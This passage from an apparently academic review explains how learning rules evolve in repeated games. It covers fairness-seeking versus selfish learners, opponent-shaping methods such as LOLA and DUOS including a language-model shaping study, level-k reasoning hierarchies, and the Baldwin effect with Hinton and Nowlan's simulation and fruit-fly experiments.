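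These models include little detail about how agents learn. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, Alex McAvoy, Julian Kates-Harbeck, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Christian Hilbe focus on the learning process. Two agents play a repeated game and occasionally revise their strategies, and their aims determine which revisions they accept.

A strategy in this model consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four combinations of moves the two players could have made in the previous round. Tit For Tat, for example, cooperates with probability 1 in the first round and after any round in which the partner cooperated, and with probability 0 otherwise.

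At each learning step, an agent considers a slightly altered strategy, in which no probability differs from the current one by more than 0.1. A selfish learner adopts it if it would raise the learner's own payoff against the partner's current strategy. The alternative rule, fairness-mediated team learning, has two aims. With probability ω, the learner adopts the altered strategy only if it raises the sum of the two players' payoffs. Otherwise, it adopts the strategy only if it brings the two payoffs closer together. The probability depends on the current payoff difference d:

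ω = exp(−d²/2σ²).

The parameter σ measures how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, a learner always looks at the joint payoff when the players' payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when their payoffs differ by 0.1, and 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

McAvoy's team simulated 100,000 pairs in a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. The pairs started with random strategies and kept learning until neither agent had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. When both agents were selfish, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and nearly all the others in mutual defection. When one agent was instead a fairness-seeking learner, more than 99% of pairs reached an efficient outcome.

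The next table gives results for other games, with the four payoffs in the order used in the first section. An outcome counts as efficient if its joint payoff is close to the highest possible.

| Game | Efficient, two selfish learners | Efficient, one selfish and one fairness-seeking | Equal payoffs, two selfish learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (1, −1, 2, 0) | 6% | over 99% | over 99% |
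| Prisoner's dilemma (3, −1, 9, 0) | 5% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 0, 5, 3) | 3% | 20% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt (5, 1, 4, 2) | 63% | 90% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt (4, 0, 3, 2) | 38% | 60% | over 99% |
| Snowdrift (3, 0, 4, −1) | 25% | 98% | 27% |
| Snowdrift (3, 0, 9, −1) | over 99% | over 99% | 22% |
| Hero (1, 3, 2, 0) | over 99% | over 99% | 32% |

In every game, over 99% of the pairs with a fairness-seeking learner ended with nearly equal payoffs. In the second prisoner's dilemma, the second snowdrift game and the hero game (another name for the battle of the sexes), the best outcome comes from taking turns. Fairness-seeking learners came to do this even though nothing in their rule refers to it.

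### How the rule escapes mutual defection

Two selfish learners who both always defect are stuck, because neither can gain by changing alone. If one of them is instead a fairness-seeking learner, it tries to raise the joint payoff because the two payoffs are equal. It starts to cooperate occasionally, which lowers its own payoff by less than it raises its partner's. The selfish partner has no reason to change yet, so a gap opens between their payoffs, and the fairness-seeking learner then tries to reduce it. Its strategy keeps changing until it happens to reward cooperation enough for the partner to respond.

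Suppose that the fairness-seeking learner follows a simplified strategy, cooperating with probability r after its partner cooperates and s after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it lowers its own payoff by 1 in that round and raises its expected payoff in the next by 2(r − s). A selfish partner therefore gains by cooperating when r − s is above one half. As it cooperates more, both agents' payoffs rise, and neither gains by returning to its earlier behavior.

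This route requires that a single cooperator raises the joint payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 0, 5 and 3, two defectors together earn 6, but a cooperator and a defector earn only 5. The fairness-seeking learner therefore rejects the first step, and no combination of the two rules escapes mutual defection. It still raises the success rate from 3% to 20%, because pairs that start with random strategies are less likely to end up defecting.

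McAvoy's team tested each part of the rule separately in the donation game. Learners that aimed only for fairness ended up with equal but often low payoffs. Learners that aimed only for a high joint payoff usually came to cooperate unconditionally, and their selfish partners exploited them. A rule that combined fairness with selfishness did about as badly as selfish learning. Thus aiming for a high joint payoff leads the learner to start cooperating, and aiming for fairness stops it from continuing when its partner gives nothing back.

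Fairness-seeking learners differ from the spiteful and altruistic agents in Alger's example in two ways. First, their partners do not need to know what they aim for, since a selfish partner responds only to their strategy. Second, the outcomes they reach in these games would also be stable between two selfish learners. Their aim changes which of several equilibria a pair finds, whereas the altruists' extra effort lasts only because of their preferences.

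To follow the rule, an agent has to judge whether a change would raise the joint payoff or narrow the gap, but not by how much. Other methods build the partner's learning process into an agent's own updates, which requires much more knowledge about the partner.

### Which aim spreads

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* uses the two-level model to study selection between the two rules. In the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the outcome depends on the learning horizon.

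| Learning horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 steps | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 steps | Each rule resists the other when it is common |
| More than about 60 steps | Fairness-seeking learning takes over from any starting share |

Over a short horizon, the fairness-seeking learner has lost reward on its first attempts at cooperation, but its partner hasn't yet begun to cooperate. Two fairness-seeking learners already do better than two selfish ones, but a selfish learner does better than a fairness-seeking one against either type. The payoff matrix for the learning rules is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma.

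Over a long horizon, two selfish learners earn about 0.06 each on average, because 6% of pairs earn 1 and most of the rest earn 0. In every other pairing, each agent earns close to 1. A rare fairness-seeking learner therefore earns about 0.94 more than the selfish learners around it. In simulations that began with one fairness-seeking learner in a thousand, fairness-seeking learners spread quickly, even though a selfish learner earns at least as much as its fairness-seeking partner in all the games studied.

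The advantage shrinks as the rule spreads, because selfish learners who mostly meet fairness-seeking partners also end up cooperating and earn nearly as much. If keeping track of the partner's payoff lowered fairness-seeking learners' own payoff by even 0.05 per round, the figures above would lead to a mixture with about 5% selfish learners.

The other prisoner's dilemmas, both stag hunts and the first snowdrift game have the same long-run result, but the intermediate stages differ. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 0, 5 and 3, for instance, fairness-seeking learners need about 100 steps before they can invade. If agents play only their neighbours on a network, a shorter horizon may be enough.

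Selfish learning can persist in the hero game and in the second snowdrift game. Selfish pairs in these games usually settle into fixed roles that give one agent more than the other. In the hero game, one earns 3 and the other 2, so an agent equally likely to get either role averages 2.5. A pair that takes turns also earns 2.5 each. The replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so the fairer learning rule has no advantage. That rule also takes longer to settle, which puts it at a disadvantage over shorter horizons.

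The comparison slightly favours the fairness-seeking rule. For each game, McAvoy's team tried 100 values of σ and usually chose the one that earned the rule the most against a selfish learner, while selfish learning has no setting to tune. The tuning is unlikely to explain the main finding, because the team reports similar results with σ = 0.25 in all the main examples. A more important limit is that only two rules compete. The results show that selfish learning can be invaded, but a third rule might invade the fairness-seeking learners in turn.

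Two extensions support the basic result. In a population of 100 agents that learn by imitating others instead of testing changes to their own strategies, a selfish imitator would always gain by switching to the fairness-seeking rule. In a donation game where the players produce different benefits, 2 and 5, equal payoffs are no longer a good measure of fairness. When the learner instead compared each payoff with what the other player would get if they swapped strategies, over 99% of pairs reached fair and efficient outcomes.

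### People against fixed computer strategies

McAvoy's team also looked for signs of selfish learning in people, using data from an earlier experiment by Hilbe and others. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money. They were not told that their opponent was a computer program with a fixed strategy. In each round, two cooperators earned 30 cents each, two defectors earned 10 cents each, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 50 cents while the cooperator earned nothing.

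Some students played against an extortionate program and others against a generous one. Against either, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. Against the strongly extortionate program, constant cooperation would have earned the student about 19 cents per round and the program 37, while constant defection would have earned the student 10. Against the strongly generous program, constant cooperation would have earned both players 30 cents per round, while constant defection would have earned the student about 22.

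| Program | Students | Cooperation in the last three rounds | Cooperation over all 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly generous | 16 | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 33.3% | 29.6% |

Students in both groups cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. Those who faced the generous program learned to cooperate, and those who faced the extortionate one did not, although the monetary gain from cooperating was similar. In the team's simulations of a single learner against the same programs, a selfish learner came to cooperate with both. Only a learner using the fairness-seeking rule failed to cooperate fully with the extortionate program, as the students had.

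Milder versions of the two programs produced a smaller difference, 64.8% against 39.5% over all rounds, which was not statistically significant with 14 students in each group. The difference disappeared when students knew they were playing a computer, which suggests that they were reacting to unfair treatment by another person and not simply finding one program harder to learn about than the other.

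The data are evidence against purely selfish learning in this setting. They are weaker evidence for the specific rule, because a student who resented exploitation, or wanted to avoid falling behind the opponent, would have behaved in much the same way. They also cannot show how such motives arose, because the students already had their preferences when they arrived and nothing in the experiment selected among them.

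### Other evidence from people and algorithms

Experiments with larger groups suggest the opposite. In public-goods games, each member of a group can contribute money that benefits everyone, and contributions usually decline over time. One explanation is that people who care about fairness stop contributing when others contribute little. Another is that confused players gradually learn how to earn more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) point out that most experiments cannot separate these explanations because they show players both their own payoffs and the decisions of others. They showed players each kind of information separately and concluded that self-interested learning matters more. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learned to move towards the choice that earned them most even in groups with computer players that chose at random,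 where there was nobody to reciprocate.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. An agent in a pair can reward or punish its partner directly, but withholding a contribution in a larger group hurts everyone, including those who cooperated. For this reason, McAvoy's team expects learning rules to have their strongest strategic effect in pairs. The team's selection results do not cover larger groups.

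A fair outcome is also weak evidence that agents aim for fairness. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. *Decoding fairness* (2024) simulates two Q-learners, each with separate estimates for proposing and responding. Fair offers emerge when the agents give enough weight to both past experience and future rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes this result and a similar one on a grid, where Q-learners reached fairer outcomes than agents that imitated others. It concludes that such learning can produce fairness without outside influences such as reputation.

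An agent that repeatedly passes up a higher immediate payoff is not necessarily generous or spiteful. The noisy learners that Couto and colleagues study pursue only their own payoffs, but they pass up higher immediate ones by mistake.

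## Selection among agents that anticipate how others learn

An agent that knows its partner is learning can choose its strategy partly to influence what the partner learns next. McNamara and colleagues' committed players influenced their partners' learning without calculating the effect. Machine-learning researchers have built agents that calculate this effect or learn to exploit it, and they call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a partner in a cooperative game.

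### The LOLA update

The best-known method is learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They contrast it with naive learning. A naive learner takes small steps in whatever direction raises its own payoff fastest, as if its partner's strategy were fixed. Let θ be a number in the agent's strategy, such as its probability of playing Hawk, and φ a number in the partner's. If V is the agent's payoff and W the partner's, the naive update is

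θ ← θ + δ ∂V/∂θ,

where δ is the step size. A LOLA learner expects its partner to take a naive step of size η, and it tries to maximise what it will earn after that step. This adds a term:

θ ← θ + δ[∂V/∂θ + η(∂V/∂φ)(∂²W/∂θ∂φ)].

The factor ∂V/∂φ measures how much the agent gains if φ rises, and ∂²W/∂θ∂φ measures how much a change in θ alters the partner's incentive to raise φ. If the partner's strategy consists of several numbers, the agent adds up the products for all of them.

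In a single round of the donation game, the added term is zero because the partner gains the same amount by defecting whatever the agent does. The term can be nonzero when the game is repeated. In the previous section's repeated game, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the partner's incentive to cooperate more is 2(r − s) − 1, where r and s are the agent's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection. The agent can raise this incentive by raising r or lowering s. When r, s and the partner's probability of cooperating are all one half, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff, so the ordinary gradient is −0.5 for both r and s, and a naive learner lowers them equally. With η = 0.2, the added term is +0.8 for r and −0.8 for s, so the LOLA learner raises r and lowers s, which moves it towards Tit For Tat.

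Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 each per round, mutual defection pays −2, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and their behaviour was consistent with Tit For Tat 81% of the time. They also paired different kinds of learner, including a second-order LOLA learner, which assumes its partner uses LOLA.

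| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not tested |

This is a table of payoffs between types, so the replicator equation can be applied to it. With only naive and LOLA learners, LOLA learners take over from any mixed start, because they earn more than naive learners against both types. Second-order learners cannot invade a population of LOLA learners, since they earn −1.17 against LOLA learners, who earn −1.04 against each other. Whether LOLA learners could invade a population of second-order learners depends on the entry missing from the table. All the figures come from one game and one step size.

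### When both agents try to shape each other

LOLA's assumption that the partner is naive is false when the partner also uses LOLA. In the first section's hawk-dove game, if the agent plays Hawk with probability x and its partner with probability y, the naive gradient is 1 − 2y and LOLA adds η(2 + 4x). This term always favours Hawk, because a partner that meets more Hawks learns to play Dove. With η = 0.1 and both probabilities starting at one half, a LOLA learner with a naive partner ends up always playing Hawk and earns 3, while the partner earns 1. Two identical LOLA learners both end up playing Hawk 75% of the time, and each earns 0.875, down from 1.5 at the start. If their starting probabilities differ slightly, the difference grows until one plays Hawk and the other Dove, as with naive learners.

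*COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents' behaviour as "arrogant" because they assume that they can shape others without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes failures of LOLA to the same assumption. It restores a term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped, which accounts for how the agent's own strategy changes the value of the partner's step.

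### Shaping without a model of the partner

LOLA needs the partner's payoffs, learning rule and strategy, though it can estimate the strategy from behaviour. Later methods instead use trial and error over a longer period. The agent plays a series of many matches with a partner that learns between them, and it is trained to maximise its total payoff over the series. It can therefore learn to accept a lower payoff early when this makes the partner more useful later. M-FOS, from 2022, learns which strategy to use in each match, while SHAPER uses one neural network whose memory carries over from match to match.

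Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the learning rule itself in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their method, DUOS, searches for an update rule that uses only the agent's own experience and payoff table. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a naive learner facing DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, while DUOS cooperated in 16%. Two DUOS agents cooperated with each other almost all the time. To check whether DUOS's final strategy alone explained the exploitation, Lee and colleagues fixed that strategy from the first match, and naive learners facing it cooperated only 14% of the time. DUOS gets cooperation by changing its behaviour as its partner learns, which a player committed to a fixed strategy cannot do.

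### Large populations of naive and LOLA learners

In these experiments, partners stay together while they learn. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) instead simulates 200,000 agents that change partners at every step. The program pairs all agents at random, each pair plays one round of a game, and each agent updates its strategy once. A strategy is a probability for each action, with no memory of earlier rounds. Each agent uses either the naive rule or LOLA with the dropped term restored, and keeps that rule for the whole simulation. Agents start with strategies scattered around equal probabilities.

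In the stag hunt, a pair that hunts stag earns s each, a hare hunter earns 1, and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 1/s, which is 56% when s = 1.8. Naive learners that start near 50% are just below this threshold, so they all end up hunting hare. LOLA's added terms push towards stag, because each agent benefits when its partner hunts stag and can make stag more attractive to its partner by hunting it too. In mixed populations with s = 1.8, everyone ended up hunting stag if more than 86% of the agents used LOLA. The required share falls as s rises and reaches zero at s = 2, where the threshold is 50% and naive learners no longer start below it.

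In the hawk-dove game, one LOLA learner training against itself settled on playing Hawk about 70% of the time, which is worse for both players than the equilibrium. In large populations of either LOLA or naive learners, however, most agents came close to always playing Hawk or always playing Dove, and the population average matched the mixed equilibrium. LOLA learners moved towards these fixed roles faster at first, but their average took longer to settle. In mixed populations, both the Hawks and the Doves were half LOLA learners and half naive ones, although Bouteiller and colleagues had expected the LOLA learners to become the Hawks.

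In rock-paper-scissors, naive learners divided into three equal groups, each nearly always playing one action. Once an agent has almost stopped using an action, it learns about that action extremely slowly, so it gets stuck. After about 4,000 steps, chance made one group larger, some agents moved to the action that beats it, and the groups began to grow and shrink in cycles. LOLA learners all converged on playing each action a third of the time. They brought the whole population to this state even when 70% of it was naive, so the variety of behaviour disappeared.

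Bouteiller and colleagues point out that the averages match equilibria because agents are paired at random. In lasting pairs, one agent would come to play Hawk and the other Dove, as happens in pairs of Cross learners.

### What a payoff table would add

The experimenters chose the shares of the two rules, and no agent reproduced or copied another's rule. The 86% threshold therefore describes how a given mixture behaves, not whether LOLA learners would reach or keep that share. Showing that they would requires the two-level model, with the payoffs recalculated at many different shares, because agents meet strategies that other partners have already influenced.

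Selection may not favour LOLA in this setting. Its added terms make an agent give up some immediate payoff to change its partner's next learning step, but among 200,000 agents it will almost never meet that partner again, so other agents get most of the benefit. The two types also earn nearly the same payoff by the end of the simulations, which leaves selection with little effect. If everyone hunts stag, both types earn s. In hawk-dove and rock-paper-scissors, all strategies earn the same once the population average is at the mixed equilibrium.

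Shaping benefits the shaper most clearly in lasting pairs, but the benefit can shrink as shapers spread. Lee and colleagues measured this in chicken, a game structured like hawk-dove in which two drivers head towards each other. They earn 3 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, it earns 1 and the other earns 4. M-FOS earned 3.91 against a naive learner, which earned 0.98. Against each other, M-FOS and SHAPER earned 0.06 and 0.26, because both kept driving straight.

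Suppose two shapers of the same kind earn 0.2 each when they meet, and two naive learners average 2.5, as they would if one swerved and the other didn't. Each type then does better than the other when it is rare, and under the replicator equation the population settles at about 64% shapers. Everyone earns 1.5, one point less than in a population of naive learners. Shapers play the role of the Hawks in Smead and Zollman's model, and naive learners adapt to the shapers.

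Lee and colleagues collected these payoffs in a tournament that weights all opponents equally, whereas selection weights them by their shares of the population, so a rule that ranks high in the tournament wouldn't necessarily spread. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Similarly, copying learners can spread without earning more than any partner.

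### Shaping between language-model agents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, one as a naive learner and the other as a shaper. Each chose actions by writing a single letter. Reinforcement learning updated the naive learner after every 20-round game. The shaper played five games in a row, with a running count of past outcomes in its prompt, and was updated only after the fifth, to raise its total payoff. The next table gives average payoffs per round after training.

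| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, and then cooperated just enough to keep its partner cooperating. Showing an ordinary learner a summary of past outcomes did not produce this behavior, so the shaper's different training matters.

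A rare shaper would invade naive learners in all four games, but the comparison does not include two shapers playing each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers would take over whatever that payoff is, because two shapers must average at least 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and a naive learner gets only 0.10 from a shaper. In chicken, two shapers that both drive straight might earn less than the 1.01 that a naive learner gets from a shaper, and the types could then coexist. In the stag hunt, a naive learner among shapers earns 3.96 out of a possible 4, so shapers would lose nearly all their advantage as they spread, and a small fitness penalty for shaping would leave some naive learners in the population.

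These results come from one small model. The agents could not talk to each other, which might make shaping easier or harder.

### Selection among depths of reasoning

Naive, LOLA and second-order LOLA learners form a hierarchy in which each learner assumes that its partner is one level lower. Economists have studied selection in a similar hierarchy of players who face a game they have not learned. In the level-k model, a type-0 player chooses at random, type 1 plays the best reply to type 0, type 2 plays the best reply to type 1, and so on. Experimenters usually classify most people as type 1 or 2.

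Dale Stahl studied such a hierarchy in 1993. His model also contained agents with fixed strategies, some of which happened to be good. A review in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the conclusion as "taking the right action is as good as being smart". A deep reasoner can work out the best strategy but earns no more from it than an agent that has always played it.

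Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, removed these fixed strategies, so that every type above 0 plays a best reply to its beliefs. He applied the replicator equation to the types and found that the benefit of deeper reasoning depends on the game.

- In coordination games, all types above 0 earn the same. In the first section's stag hunt, hare is the best reply to a random player and also to a hare hunter, so all of them hunt hare.
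- In games like hawk-dove, types coexist. Suppose two Hawks lose 2 each, a Hawk takes 2 from a Dove and leaves it nothing, and two Doves earn 1 each. Type 1 plays Dove, type 2 Hawk, type 3 Dove again, and so on. The population settles at one third Hawks, where every type earns 2/3, however deeply it reasons.
- In some games that players can solve by ruling out bad strategies step by step, the deepest types take over.

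The traveller's dilemma belongs to the last group. Two players each name a number from 0 to 200. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. A type-1 player names about 196, and each deeper type names a lower number than the type before it. When players can't observe each other's types, selection favours the deepest type.

Mohlin also considered agents that can recognise their own type and lower types. Two agents of the same type then play the game's only equilibrium, in which both name 0 and earn nothing. If a type-1 player names 196 and a type-2 player replies with 195, the type-1 player earns 193 and the type-2 player earns 197. Each does far better with the other type than with its own, so the replicator equation leads to about half of each. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), extends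 the model to agents that reason about the average of past play and again finds that lower types coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

Selection does not necessarily favour correct reasoning. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) models competition between biased and unbiased reasoners. According to the workshop review, a bias resembling wishful thinking dominates under the conditions that best fit experimental data.

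### Costs and new games

Mohlin did not subtract anything from payoffs for reasoning but noted that doing so would help types that reason in fewer steps. In the hawk-dove example, if each step of reasoning lowers the payoff by 0.05, type 3 disappears because it plays Dove like type 1 but loses more payoff. The population settles at 73% type 0 and 27% type 1, since random players produce enough Hawks on their own, and type 2 cannot invade. In the stag hunt, the same deduction leaves only type 1 once hare hunting is established.

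Robalino and Robson's model shows why new games have the opposite effect. Players move one after another, and each knows its own payoffs but not those of the others. At the start of each period a new possible outcome appears, and the outcomes that the players' moves lead to are then drawn at random. A naive player learns each combination of outcomes from scratch, while a sophisticated player learns which of any two outcomes each other player prefers.

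A game with two moves and two options per move has four endings. Ten possible outcomes give 10,000 different games, but each player has only 45 pairs of outcomes to compare. An eleventh outcome adds 4,641 games but only ten pairs. A sophisticated player, who learns others' preferences between pairs, can therefore keep up with new outcomes long after a naive player, who learns each game separately, has fallen behind.

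Robalino and Robson prove that this advantage is decisive when new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate. The type that takes over knows the others' preferences and chooses its best move given how they will respond. If outcomes arrive too fast, nobody has time to learn the preferences, and if they arrive slowly enough, naive players can learn each game separately. Fixed types like Stahl's have no single right move to rely on when new outcomes keep appearing. Qi and Vul similarly argue in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* that theorists usually study games too simple to require an understanding of other minds.

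## How learning changes the speed and direction of selection

Learning can change the course of selection even if offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. An agent born with almost the right behaviour may learn the rest, survive and reproduce. Its inherited traits then spread, although they would have been useless without learning. If the best behaviour stays the same for long enough, later generations may be born with more of what their ancestors had to learn. This is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* calls the name a misnomer, because Morgan and Osborn also discovered the effect in 1896 and because it combines several effects.

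Baldwin argued against the Lamarckian idea that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired. According to *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), he considered it redundant because intelligence already lets organisms adapt during their lives and so leave more offspring.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

The best-known demonstration is Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Their agents have a neural network with 20 possible connections. Exactly one combination is useful, and all others are equally worthless. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms: 1 (correct), 0 (incorrect) and ? (open to learning).

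Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, lists the settings. The population has 1,000 agents. At the start, each gene is ? with probability one half, and 1 or 0 with probability one quarter each. An agent has up to 1,000 trials, and in each it sets all its open connections at random. If it hits on the right combination, it recognises this and stops. Its payoff is

1 + 19n/1000,

where n is the number of trials it has left. Agents become parents in proportion to their payoffs, and each child combines the genes of two parents. Children inherit the question marks but not the settings that their parents found. There is no mutation.

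A single 0 makes success impossible, and only 0.3% of the first generation have none. Belew calculates that about two agents in the first 1,000 succeed. They leave several times as many offspring as the others, which is enough for selection to begin. In the run that Houghton (2024) describes in *Cooperation as well as learning*, the 0s disappeared within about 20 generations. About 55% of the genes were then 1 and 45% were ?, and these proportions stopped changing. The population had produced about 20,000 agents, far fewer than the roughly one million ways to set 20 connections.

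The payoff formula shows how learning helped. The table gives the average payoff of an agent with some open genes and 1s everywhere else.

| Open genes | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 1.01 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 19.4 | 20 |

Without learning, the payoff would be 20 for the one right combination and 1 for everything else, so selection would have nothing to act on until an agent was born with all 20 connections right. With learning, an agent born with more of the connections right finds the rest sooner and gets a higher payoff, so selection can favor agents that are only partly right at birth.

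Hinton and Nowlan attribute the surviving question marks to weak selection, because an agent with few open genes needs only a few trials. This explanation works for the last five, which together lower the payoff by just 3%, but it can't fully explain why about nine remained. An agent with nine open genes earns 11.7, and replacing one of them with a 1 would raise that by 30%. The lack of mutation probably matters too. Much of the later population descends from a few early successes, and if all of those agents had a ? at the same gene, no 1 was left there for selection to favour.

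Cooperation can also create such a slope. Houghton removed the open genes and put 1,024 agents into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. The average agent soon had 16 correct genes. This number then rose only slowly towards 20, because groups of such agents already succeed 97% of the time. Without cooperation, the population did not find the right combination.

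### Criticism of the simulation

Belew points out that some of the simulation's assumptions are unrealistic. The simulated agents guess afresh each time, whereas real learners build on earlier attempts, though doing so would make learning more effective. The agents also have to recognise when their wiring is right. Each connection has its own gene, whereas in nature complicated developmental processes lie between genes and brains.

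A more serious objection concerns the comparison with agents that do not learn. Hinton and Nowlan reported that these agents never solved the problem. They argued that mating would break up the right combination, so an agent born with it would have fewer than one equally good child on average. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari show that this argument is wrong in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014). Such an agent mates 20 times as often as an ordinary agent, and about one in 19 of its children inherits the whole combination, so it has slightly more than one equally good child on average.

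They then simulated 1,000 agents without learning, starting with equal numbers of 1s and 0s. The right combination took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. A population of this size produces it by chance about once in 1,000 generations, so about 14 runs should succeed if most discoveries spread. Selection without learning can therefore keep the right combination but takes a long time to find it.

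In an infinite population that reproduces asexually, some agents have the right combination from the start. Santos and colleagues calculate that nearly everyone has it after about 15 generations, so learning hardly helps. An earlier analysis estimated hundreds of millions of generations because it wrongly assumed that genes were reshuffled at random every generation. The benefit of learning in this problem thus depends on the population being small compared with the number of combinations.

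Hinton and Nowlan said that the effect matters only where selection alone would search badly, and that nobody knows how often this happens in nature. Santos and colleagues found no clear empirical evidence for the effect as of 2014. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of chess-playing agents, notes that earlier computer demonstrations used only toy problems.

### When learning hides differences

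Learning can also slow selection by letting agents with poor innate responses catch up. Daniel Papaj modelled insects adapting to a single plant species, and Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009) analyse his model in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*. Each insect is born with a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. In each of 100 trials, it closes about 6% of the remaining distance to 1. Its payoff is 1 minus the square of its average distance from the ideal over its lifetime.

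The next table compares two of these insects with two of Hinton and Nowlan's agents. The gain is the payoff with learning divided by the payoff without it.

| Type | Payoff without learning | Payoff with learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open genes, 8 correct | 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 open genes, 10 correct | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Insect born at 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.982 | 2.7 |
| Insect born at 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.996 | 1.2 |

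Suppose each pair starts with equal shares, which then grow in proportion to payoffs for one generation. The agents with ten correct genes stay at 50% without learning and rise to 71% with it. The insects born at 0.6 rise to 70% without learning but only to 50.3% with it. Every insect does better when it learns, but their payoffs become nearly equal, so selection barely changes their shares. This is known as the hiding effect.

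Paenke and colleagues derive the condition that separates the two cases. Let x be how close a type's innate behaviour is to the ideal, and g(x) its gain from learning.

- If g rises with x, learning speeds selection up.
- If g falls with x, learning slows selection down.
- If g is the same for all types, learning makes no difference.

With two types, this happens because selection multiplies the ratio of their shares by the ratio of their payoffs each generation, and learning multiplies the payoff ratio by the ratio of their gains. The general proof assumes that payoffs rise steadily with x across the population and that g either rises throughout or falls throughout. The result is exact for one generation and approximate for later ones. It doesn't cover a population that has to cross from one peak to another.

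In the continuous replicator equation, whether learning speeds up or slows selection depends on payoff differences instead of ratios. If learning raises two payoffs from 1 and 2 to 3 and 4, it slows selection when generations are separate but has no effect in continuous time. In Papaj's example, learning also shrinks the difference, from 0.48 to 0.01, so it slows selection in both models.

The effect of learning on the speed of evolution also depends on how much agents learn and on the shape of the payoff curve. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork evolved pattern-recognition networks and found that the genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which adaptability during life speeds up evolution if the payoff is exp(−x⁴) and slows it down if the payoff is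 Gaussian.

### An experiment with fruit flies

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found both effects in fruit flies. The flies could lay eggs on pineapple or orange, and the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid on one of the two. In some populations, the experimenters first let the flies learn which fruit to avoid by temporarily adding a bitter chemical to it. The table shows the flies' innate preference for the favoured fruit, measured by the percentage of eggs they laid on it.

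| Favoured fruit | Start | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42 | 48 | 55 |
| Orange | 58 | 72 | 66 |

Learning sped up selection for pineapple and slowed selection for orange. Paenke and colleagues suggest that flies gain most from learning when their innate preference is intermediate. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the other one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. The gain from learning would then rise with innate preference for the right fruit in the pineapple populations, which started below one half, and fall in the orange populations, which started above it.

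Their simulation based on this idea reproduced the pattern. But they chose a gain function that peaks at one half, so the simulation shows only that the explanation could work. They say other explanations are possible.

### Learning in games

The best behaviour is fixed in these examples, but in a game it depends on what others do, so learning can change which types selection favours as well as how fast they spread. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning turned a flat fitness landscape into a hill. In the five-player game of McNamara and colleagues, other players' learning turns a flat landscape into a valley with the unbiased strategy at the bottom, so selection favours extreme strategies.

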